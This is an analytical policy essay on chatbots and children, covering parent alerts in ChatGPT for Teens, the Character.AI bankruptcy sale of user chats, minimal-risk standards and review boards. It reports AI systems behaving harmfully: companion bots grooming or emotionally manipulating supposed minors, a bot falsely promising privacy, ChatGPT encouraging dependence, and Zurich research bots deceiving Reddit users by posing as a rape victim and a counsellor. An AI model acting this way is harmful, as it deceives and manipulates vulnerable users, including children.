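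The Institute also found what looks like a product test. A tester claimed to have gone four days without sleep and to be hearing voices. Well into that conversation, ChatGPT showed two answers and asked which the user preferred, explaining that this was feedback on a new version. Most of the Institute's accounts gave ages under 18, so OpenAI probably asks real teenagers for such comparisons too. Someone losing touch with reality is in no state to help evaluate a product, even if choosing between two answers is usually harmless. ChatGPT's own replies expressed concern about the symptoms.

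### Tests of the alerts to parents

The promise of an alert if their child seems to be in danger is probably the feature most likely to persuade parents to allow ChatGPT. If the alerts don't work, parents have consented to a safer product than the one their child is using.

The Institute first tried to find out what sets off an alert. Its testers opened more than a dozen accounts for invented teenagers, linked each to a parent account, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No alerts arrived, though OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour.

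In a separate test lasting several weeks, before the teen version launched, the testers sent 990 prompts from an account set up as a 13-year-old's. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them called for crisis resources. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts, 251 of them serious, from another such account. The parent account again received two alerts, this time within an hour, but neither showed when the conversation had taken place.

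OpenAI objected that a link between accounts takes about three hours to become active. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before then, which would make the findings inaccurate. The Institute stood by its conclusion and answered that it had linked some accounts for more than three hours and others for less. Its reply would be stronger if it had published the number in each group. Still, OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after seeing the draft report, so parents had no way of knowing about it either. ABC News adds that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

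Another test avoided this problem. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, linked four accounts of supposed 13-year-olds to parent accounts and waited at least a day before starting. Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that researchers asked the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs from each account between 13 and 16 October. The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received no alerts in at least five days of checking, and none of the four parents received one about eating disorders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the Center said that alerts failed in almost all cases. That may be true if the Center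 counted every worrying conversation, but half of the parents did receive an alert.

The Center's results suggest that OpenAI's objection can't explain every missing alert. They also count against the Institute's theory that an account needs weeks of worrying history to trigger an alert, because two nearly new accounts each triggered one in minutes. Trained reviewers at OpenAI decide whether to contact a parent, so they may account for some of the variation. Parents can't assume that their child is fine because they haven't received an alert. Both tests are too small to show how often the system misses a real child, but OpenAI could settle that by publishing its own figures.

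OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August, but the Institute found that they didn't start until 10 September. A parent who gave permission in August because of those alerts had been misinformed.

### What it would mean to ask a child

Suppose a company wants to test its long-memory feature on 14-year-olds. With a parent's permission, it could also obtain something close to real assent.

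It would begin with an explanation that fits on a phone screen. The company could say that it is testing a chatbot that remembers everything you tell it, that it will pick at random who gets the chatbot, and that it will ask you every month how lonely you feel. It should add that nobody knows yet whether the feature is good for people your age. The explanation must be simple as well as short. After the teen version launched, ChatGPT's replies to the Institute's mental health prompts became about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth.

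The company would then ask the child to explain in their own words what it will record and what happens if they say no. If the answers were wrong, it would explain again, and if they were still wrong, it would leave the child out of the trial. *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (2004), a review by James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel, found that a longer conversation with a person worked best. A company can't arrange that for every user, but it can for the few thousand in a trial. It shouldn't leave these conversations to the chatbot being tested, since a child who already likes the chatbot may agree to please it.

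A 14-year-old who was curious in September may be miserable by January, so the company would ask for the child's agreement again every few months and whenever the test changed. As in research, the child's refusal would override the parents' permission, and closing the window would count as refusing. A child who refused would keep the ordinary chatbot and wouldn't be asked again the next day.

Leaving the test should take one tap, and the child should keep all their saved work. The company would delete the test data where it could and stop training on the child's chats. Leaving is harder to make painless when the chatbot is a companion, because the character may suddenly lose all its memories. The company would have to warn children about this before they start, or let them keep the memories as a document.

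### When asking a parent is dangerous

Some teenagers can't safely ask their parents. The invented teenagers in the Institute's alert test include Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father. "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now," a tester wrote as Amara. The Institute counts the missing alerts as failures, but alerting Amara's father might have been worse than sending no alert.

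The Code of Federal Regulations already lets a review board replace parental permission with another protection for research on children in such families. A chatbot company could similarly let a teenager name a different adult, such as an aunt or a school nurse, as their emergency contact.

The objection is much weaker for experiments and training. A teenager who can't ask a parent can stay out of both and still use the chatbot to find a shelter or ask about their sexuality. The ordinary version may also be risky, but in that case making it safer would help the teenager more than requiring a parent's consent.

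People may click through repeated requests for consent just as they click through terms of service. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. The visual response fell sharply the second time people saw the same warning, but fell less if the warning's appearance changed. This is a good reason not to ask for consent at the start of every chat, but a weaker objection to asking a few times a year and requiring an answer in the child's own words. Many children will ignore even these occasional requests, and the company will have to count them as refusing. Those who volunteer may then be less typical of teenagers in general, a limitation that medical researchers have always accepted.

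### Withdrawal and the sale of Character.AI's chats

Even people who understood what they agreed to may be unable to withdraw their consent later. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, including users' conversations with AI companions that many had treated as friends, therapists or lovers. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of this data, which they say covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

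Character.AI argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer of user chats, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". A chatbot told users who asked about privacy, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay," according to the Trustee's filing, which Smalley (2026) quotes in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. A 13-year-old is more likely to remember that promise than the policy. The Trustee also wanted the company to document earlier versions of the policy and how it told users about changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). Without that record, nobody can tell what a given user accepted.

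On 17 November Judge Brendan Shannon ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The opening bidder for the app and the chats was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed four days earlier with backing from a New York investment firm. Brinsa reports that the company's signed offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users being asked again.

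Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million and reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts. A court hearing on the sale is due in December. Disney won a separate $20 million package that includes a licence to some of the technology. The company says this package gives Disney no access to user data.

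Under HHS guidance, researchers may usually keep and analyse data they collected before a participant withdrew from a study. But they must stay within what the participant agreed to, and they can't normally sell identifiable conversations. When Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in 2025, it kept their old conversations. The states say it had lacked adequate age checks since 2022, so many children's chats are probably in accounts marked as adult.

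The court could allow the sale of chats only from users who opt in, and order the deletion of chats from minors and from anyone who doesn't reply. Deletion has a precedent. In 2000 Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The FTC and many states objected, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Deleting Character.AI's chats would protect its users less, because the sale also includes its AI models. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the company may have built those models from data it had no right to collect, and that the court should find out before anyone buys them.

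## How risky chatbots are by the standard of minimal risk

A US review board may approve research that offers children no direct benefit only if the risk is minimal or slightly above minimal, even when a parent gives permission. Applying that limit to chatbots means comparing their risks with the harm and discomfort that children ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. This is difficult partly because people disagree about whose daily life to use, and partly because most studies of chatbots and children record what the chatbot wrote but not what happened to any child.

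### Whose daily life counts

The definition could refer to the daily life of an ordinary healthy child in fairly safe surroundings, or to the daily life of the children in the study. The second reading would let researchers expose children to greater risks if those children already lived in greater danger. In Baltimore's old housing, for example, children swallowed lead dust every day. Judging by those children's own lives, a board could call some further exposure to lead a minimal risk for them, though it would never say the same for children in new suburban homes.

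Most commentators therefore use the healthy child as the standard, including the Institute of Medicine, as Rid, Emanuel and Wendler note in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (2010). A few board chairs apparently don't. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 chairs of American review boards in 2002. Only 2% considered a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the spine with a needle, minimal risk for healthy 11-year-olds, but 6% considered it minimal risk for ill children who had already had many. Being used to the procedure may make a child less frightened of it, but doesn't make it safer.

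Judging a chatbot's risks against those of the particular child's life would give perverse results. A suicidal 15-year-old already faces a high risk of death, so almost any risk from a chatbot would seem small by comparison. The healthy child's life is a shifting standard, because it changes as companies release products. About four-fifths of British children now use chatbots, so a company could argue that talking to one is simply part of daily life. That argument would let a company make any risk count as minimal by spreading it widely enough. Rid and colleagues suggest a better comparison, with activities that people consider appropriate even when the participant gains nothing, such as a car trip to do charitable work.

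### The risks of cars and basketball

In *Quantifying the Federal Minimal Risk Standard* (2005), David Wendler and colleagues estimated the risks that healthy American children ordinarily face. Car trips carry the highest risk of death, at about 0.06 deaths per million trips for children up to 14 and 0.4 per million for those aged 15 to 19. Sport causes more injuries. For every million times someone plays basketball, about 1,900 people are hurt, including 180 with broken bones and 58 with permanent disabilities.

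The chairs Shah and colleagues surveyed in 2002 had no such figures, and their ratings of procedures done on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research varied widely. The rows below don't add up to 100% because some chairs answered "don't know".

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
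| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Drug study with a 1-in-100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

Shah and colleagues thought that most chairs were too cautious about the drug study, because they put the risk of death from one rush-hour car trip at about 1 in 100,000, the same as the study's. That figure can't be right, because it would give a child who took two such trips a day about a 0.7% chance of dying in a crash each year. Wendler, who worked on both papers, later arrived at a figure more than 150 times lower for children of that age. The cautious majority was therefore probably right, rather than the 37% who would have allowed the study.

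Of these procedures, the survey of sexual activity is the most like a chatbot, because it can cause distress but no physical injury. Nearly half the chairs called it minimal risk, while about a fifth thought it too risky to approve without a direct benefit. Boards would probably disagree at least as much about a chatbot.

Rid and colleagues wanted boards to rely less on intuition. In their method, a board lists the possible harms, grades each on a seven-level scale, estimates how likely each one is, and compares that likelihood with the chance of an equally bad harm in an acceptable everyday activity. Mild nausea counts as "negligible" and death as "catastrophic". A psychotic episode lasting weeks is "major", like losing a finger, and major depression that recurs for decades is "severe", like paraplegia. A board could already grade the feared harms of chatbots on this scale, although the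 scale's examples assume healthy adults. But it couldn't estimate their likelihood, because nobody knows how often a chatbot causes psychosis or depression in a child.

The result would also depend on the period the board chose. By Wendler's figures, taking two car trips a day for a year gives a 16-year-old about a 290 in a million risk of dying. If a year of using a chatbot caused 10 extra suicides per million 16-year-olds, the risk would be about a thirtieth of that from the car trips, and a board might call it minimal. Yet among 10 million teenage users, it would mean about 100 more deaths every year. So meeting the standard wouldn't be enough to show that a chatbot with millions of young users was safe.

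### Tests with invented teenagers

Much of the evidence on harm comes from adults who pretend to be teenagers and record the chatbots' replies. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes 50 hours of conversation between 50 Character.AI bots and researchers posing as five children aged 12 to 15. The researchers counted 669 harmful replies, about one every five minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 involved emotional manipulation. One bot, playing a 34-year-old teacher, confessed romantic feelings to a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. Another told a supposed 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants.

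An ordinary child might not encounter harm at this rate. The researchers, who work for a campaign group, first talked to each bot for 15 minutes and continued with only the 26 that offered ideas and asked questions. They sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. They also counted every harmful reply separately, so one bad conversation could add many to the total. But we can conclude without a representative sample that a company shouldn't let an adult character simulate sex with a child.

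Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* (2025) describes a more even-handed test by the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues. They gave 25 popular chatbots three scenarios used to train health workers, about self-harm, sexual assault and drug use. General-purpose chatbots failed to refer the simulated teenager to a helpline or similar resource in about a quarter of conversations. Companion chatbots did worse on all five measures, which included empathy and recognising when someone needs a human professional. The researchers didn't compare the chatbots with clinicians, so we don't know how a school nurse would have scored.

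The newest large test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment of ChatGPT, published in October 2026. Besides testing the alerts to parents, the Institute sent 390 prompts about mental health from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the teen version launched. Psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201.

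| Share of replies that did this | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Some changes were larger than the overall averages suggest. The share of ChatGPT's replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on drug use. In a crisis, almost every reply before the launch had asked a follow-up question, such as whether the user still felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards.

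The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. OpenAI disputed this, saying the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The rating depends partly on the Institute's requirement that a chatbot catch at least 95% of crises, which is strict but reasonable when the subject is suicide. The two rounds of tests took place weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model may have caused some of the differences between their results. The Institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused every romantic or sexual role-play in the tests. A reply that tells a depressed 13-year-old to talk to her mother and see a doctor would be better with a phone number, but leaving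 it out doesn't show that she would come to harm.

Short tests may also miss problems that develop slowly. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes 180 test conversations in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, raised hateful ideas with ten AI systems. About one in thirty replies from mainstream systems was high-risk, and such replies became more likely as a conversation went on. But the conversations lasted at most ten prompts, which a teenager can get through in a few minutes.

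### From bad replies to harmed children

A harmful reply doesn't always cause harm, since a teenager may laugh at it or close the app. A child can also be harmed without receiving any reply that a tester would mark as harmful. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers this kind of risk. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. Each answer may be sensible, but the child may stop talking to the friends. Nobody yet knows how often this happens.

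Researchers have to study people to find out whether chatbots harm them, and the simplest evidence is a collection of cases. The New York Times investigation of OpenAI in November 2025 found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases like these show that serious harm is possible, and sometimes how it might happen, but not how common it is or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

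Medical records are a little better as evidence because researchers can also count the patients who had no reported problem. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), by Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues, reports a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. In 38 cases, clinicians' notes suggested that a chatbot might have made things worse, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number is probably higher, since clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots. But the notes don't establish that the chatbot was the cause, and the researchers had no comparison group.

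Surveys cover far more people, but it is hard to tell cause from effect in their results. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). Daily users of AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI may make people depressed, or depressed people may use it more. In *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice to see which came first. Mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This is some of the best evidence about the direction of the effect in children, and it is fairly reassuring, though the study predates today's companions. The OpenAI and MIT trial left the direction unclear for heavy use, and it included no children.

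Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies how people and AI interact, asked in Science News whether "the average teenager" is at risk or whether the upsetting examples are "extreme exceptions". More tests with invented teenagers won't answer that question. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* found that emotional harms had been documented among both adults and minors, but that scientific evidence about minors was limited.

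### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. By September 2026 it had over 1 billion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If the shares had stayed the same, the numbers would be about 1.5 million and 700,000.

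These figures mainly measure how many people need help, though some critics take them as counts of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many people think about suicide, and some will mention it to a chatbot if they use one. In 2023 about 16% of American high-school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Even if each had done so in only one week of the year, that would be about 0.3% in an average week, or twice OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's users are mostly adults and live all over the world, but it shows that we would expect a number like 1.2 million even if ChatGPT didn't affect anyone's mood. To measure harm, researchers would need to know whether these people fared worse than similar people who didn't use ChatGPT.

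The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users without these signs, it would add 800,000 people to the count.

OpenAI estimated that another 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This figure is better evidence of the product's effects than the other two, because suicidal thoughts and psychosis can have causes other than a chatbot, while attachment to ChatGPT depends on the product. Attachment isn't always harmful, though, and OpenAI didn't show how many of these people were worse off.

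If ChatGPT just met the Institute's 95% threshold, it would still respond badly to one in twenty of the 1.2 million people, or 60,000 every week. OpenAI gave no separate figure for children.

### What children might gain

The best evidence of benefit concerns learning, and it is mixed. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article from November 2026, describes a Stanford University review that found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

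An experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students suggests why. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice, some a tutoring version that offered hints written with teachers' help, and some no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practiced without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

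ChatGPT for Teens includes a tutoring mode, but students can easily avoid it. In the Institute's tests with the mode off, ChatGPT completed the homework in all 80 attempts, though it usually suggested turning the mode on first. Before the launch, it had completed the homework about 80% of the time. Parents can schedule the mode to turn on automatically at certain hours, but a teenager can leave it by deleting one word from a message.

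There is less evidence about emotional benefits. In RAND's 2025 survey, about 93% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. This is some evidence of benefit, although people also like chatbots that flatter them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that adults felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, about as much as after talking to another person. The longest study in that paper lasted a week, and a teenager might feel better every evening for a year but still end it with fewer friends. Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reduced adults' symptoms in a closely supervised trial, but clinicians don't monitor conversations with ordinary chatbots.

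### Four uses and the tier each would fall in

Subpart D does not govern the sale of chatbots, but if researchers proposed giving one to 14-year-olds for six months, a board's decision should depend on what the children would do with it. The Virginia report found little point in treating "AI companions" as a separate category for policy, and that seems right, because a child can use the same chatbot for algebra and for comfort.

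**Homework help** would probably count as minimal risk under section 404. The worst effect Bastani and colleagues measured was a lower exam score, a risk children ordinarily run when they copy from a friend or have a poor tutor. A board should still prefer the version that gives hints. It should also approve only a tool that stays on schoolwork, because evidence about homework can't justify the risks of the other topics a general-purpose chatbot will discuss.

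**Sexual role-play** does not belong in any tier. It offers a child no benefit that could justify the risk under section 405, and the risk is far more than a minor increase over minimal. Section 407 wouldn't permit it either, because adult testers can find out whether a chatbot will do this without exposing a child to it. Researchers can rule it out without proof of lasting harm, just as they could if the other party were an adult stranger. But accurate answers to a teenager's questions about puberty, contraception or sexual orientation are surely no riskier than a confidential survey of children's sexual activity, which 73% of chairs in Shah and colleagues' study thought a board could approve. Keeping children away from products meant for adults is difficult. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that none of the four companion services it examined had robust age checks.

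**Talk about self-harm** belongs under section 405 because it might directly benefit a distressed teenager. But ordinary chatbots would have trouble meeting that section's requirement to do at least as well as the available alternatives. When the Institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. After its teen version launched, ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in 12% of its replies to suicide and self-harm prompts that called for one.

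Many of these teenagers may well tell nobody if they can't tell a chatbot, and for them an imperfect chatbot may well be better than silence. That is a good reason not to make chatbots refuse to discuss suicide. But a company could offer the same chatbot with a trained person on call, rather than offering it alone. Specialised apps aren't automatically safer. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports that one popular therapy app failed to recognise signs of psychiatric emergencies, and that two others disappeared from app stores during testing without referring their users to other care.

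The evidence is thinnest for **open-ended companionship**. McStay and Bakir (2026), in *Do AI Companions Understand?*, surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who use AI companions and found that most believe the AI can think or understand. When a tester told ChatGPT for Teens that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025) reports that when companion services went down, some users in a large online community described anxiety, disrupted sleep and neglected responsibilities. This evidence makes dependence plausible, but it doesn't show how many children become dependent or whether they recover when they stop.

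A board should be reluctant to call a risk minimal when nobody has measured it. For healthy children, the board couldn't easily use section 405, because no study has shown that companionship from a chatbot does them lasting good. Section 406 wouldn't cover them. That leaves only section 407, under which the board couldn't approve the study by itself. For children who are very lonely, a board might accept a prospect of direct benefit, but it would then have to compare the chatbot with other help, such as a youth club or a counsellor.

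## Who could review releases, and how well review boards work

AI companies don't have to submit their plans for general-purpose chatbots to a review board, so nobody outside the companies sorts the chatbots' uses into tiers before release. Several kinds of bodies could do this, and they differ in how much they would know and whether the company could ignore them.

### What a review board does with a study

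Every American review board must have at least five members, according to PolicyRisk. They must include a scientist, a nonscientist, and someone with no other connection to the institution. The institution must also document any ties it has to members, as Health Information & the Law explains, and members can't vote on a study in which they have a conflicting interest.

Researchers send the board a protocol, a written plan of whom they will recruit, what they will do and what they will measure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the board must find, among other things, that the design is sound and avoids unnecessary risk to participants, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and knowledge expected from the study. If a company proposed a trial of the long-memory chatbot, the board might ask why the trial couldn't start with adults, and who would respond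 if a child taking part became suicidal.

A review board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. The institution's leaders can cancel a study the board has approved but can't go ahead with one it has rejected. Researchers need the board's agreement before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate danger. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can suspend or end them. OpenAI's expert testers had none of these powers over the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

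### What a monitoring board adds

A review board mainly judges plans, and between its yearly reviews it depends on the researchers to report problems. Large or dangerous trials therefore often also have a data and safety monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and a statistician with no stake in the outcome. This board sees the results for each group while the trial is running, when the researchers usually can't, and can recommend stopping the trial under rules set in advance. The sponsor formally makes the decision, but would find it hard to justify ignoring the board's recommendation.

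In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this practice on patients whose heartbeats the drugs had already steadied. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs. These drugs had steadied patients' heartbeats but made the patients more likely to die. In the published results, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo.

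A chatbot that users rate highly could harm them in a similar way. A monitoring board would notice the harm only if the company collected better evidence than ratings, such as users' regular answers to questions about loneliness and sleep. The board could then compare the groups within months.

### Who could do this for chatbots

The easiest option is a panel inside the company. Microsoft Research has an ethics review board registered with the federal government, but the board reviews studies of people, not every product launch. After the outcry over its emotion study, Facebook announced in October 2014 that a panel of its senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff would look more closely at research on sensitive subjects. Such a panel would have given the emotion study some of the scrutiny it missed when Cornell's board decided not to review it, but everyone on the panel worked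 for Facebook.

OpenAI's council is made up of outside experts, including specialists in psychology, psychiatry and how people use computers. But it only advises, and the company writes in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Outside advisers may well improve a product, but they can't protect users from a decision the company is determined to make.

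A year before the Facebook controversy, *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013) proposed a more formal system of review within companies. The Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department or industry would commission a set of ethical principles, like the Belmont Report. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee with fixed rules, made up of employees trained in different fields, such as law and engineering. Calo preferred these committees to university boards because companies must work quickly and protect trade secrets.

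The committee would quickly approve projects clearly intended to benefit consumers and look harder at others, such as a test of how many advertisements cinema-goers will sit through before they demand a refund. If the committees were rigorous and open enough, the FTC might offer companies that used them some protection from enforcement. Calo expected companies to try to game the system but thought that having to think their experiments through would still make them behave better. He later said that such a committee would have given Facebook set criteria and a record of when and why it approved the emotion study, according to Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*.

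A record would also help users, since a court or regulator could read it. But good intentions are a poor reason to fast-track a change. OpenAI meant the April 2025 update to make ChatGPT more helpful, so a committee might have approved it with little review. It would be safer to decide which changes to fast-track by how much harm they could do and how easily the company could reverse them.

Commercial review boards already do similar work for drug companies, which pay them to review trials. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that these boards reviewed 48% of experimental drug studies in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. A government regulator would be more independent. The FDA generally has 30 days to object to a company's plan for the first trial of a new drug, can halt the trial later, and must protect the company's trade secrets. A public panel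 like the one in section 407 would suit a few hard questions, such as whether healthy children should have AI companions at all, but would be far too slow for routine updates.

| Body | Independence | Power to stop a release | Access to data | Speed | Trade secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company panel | Low, since the company picks the members | Only if the company grants it | Potentially full | Days | Stay inside the company |
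| Calo's board | Low, but with outside principles | Depends on its rules | Potentially full | Fast track for some tests | Stay inside the company |
| Commercial board | Moderate, since the company pays | Only if the law requires its approval | What the company submits | Often weeks | Protected by contract |
| Government regulator | High, though open to political pressure | Yes, if the law grants it | Whatever the law lets it demand | Weeks or months | Protected by law |
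| Public panel | High | Usually advises the official who decides | What the company submits | Months or longer | Hard to protect during public comment |

Review bodies that a company controls have the easiest access to its data. A law could give an outside monitoring board a right to that data.

### The covert study on Reddit

The University of Zurich's ethics committee had a chance to prevent the secret persuasion study on Reddit. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee considered four proposed studies in April 2024, and only this one involved AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and fully obey the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted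 Secret AI Experiment*. The university added that such advice was not legally binding.

The researchers nonetheless told the forum's moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and gave an approval number. They had run the study from November 2024 to March 2025, posting 1,783 comments, by the count in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They ignored the advice about the platform's rules and told nobody until they had finished. They also falsely told the software that profiled users that those people had given informed consent.

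The researchers also changed the experiment. The forum's moderators, writing as the CMV Mod Team (2025) in *META*, reported that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, but that the researchers switched to arguments personalised to each user without consulting it. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that bots had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor in some comments.

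After the moderators complained, the committee's chair told them that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. But the university defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Once the moderators made the affair public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. The university told Swissinfo that it wasn't responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began. If that timing is right, the researcher kept relying on the university's review after the university had stopped supervising the work.

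In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says a committee should allow a study without consent only if the risk is minimal, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the intrusion. The researchers should tell people as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the Reddit moderators' permission, just as researchers must ask a school before studying its pupils.

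The study probably fails the test about other methods. OpenAI had compared chatbot replies with human ones by having people score replies to existing threads from the same forum without knowing which were which. This design deceives nobody on the forum, though it can't show whether an argument changes the mind of the person who started the thread. Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI in New Zealand, describes it in RNZ's *Research, ethics, and artificial intelligence* (2025). He doubts that any ethics committee there would have accepted the Zurich researchers' reason for not seeking consent.

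The Zurich committee noticed two of the main problems months before the study began, but it could not make the researchers follow its advice and had no way of finding out what they were doing. Hurst admits that she might not have predicted that a bot would pose as a trauma therapist, but someone checking a sample of comments during the first week could have noticed it.

### How well boards perform

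Researchers know much more about how slow and inconsistent review boards are than about whether they keep people safe. In a 2011 review of 43 studies of American boards, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found wide differences in how long boards took and what they decided, but little evidence on whether boards protected participants.

In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues reported submitting the same low-risk study to review boards at 43 veterans' clinics. One board exempted it from review, and another rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Most of the boards sent the application back at least once, usually over the wording of the consent form, and only 12% of them required a change of substance. Two insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants. These results support the complaint that boards focus on formalities, though such a safe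 study may have had little of substance to fix.

Boards can also approve things they shouldn't. In 2009 GAO investigators made up a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens and submitted a fake trial of it to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, but the third approved it. A company that can choose its own board needs only one approval, so for children's chatbots a regulator should probably assign the board.

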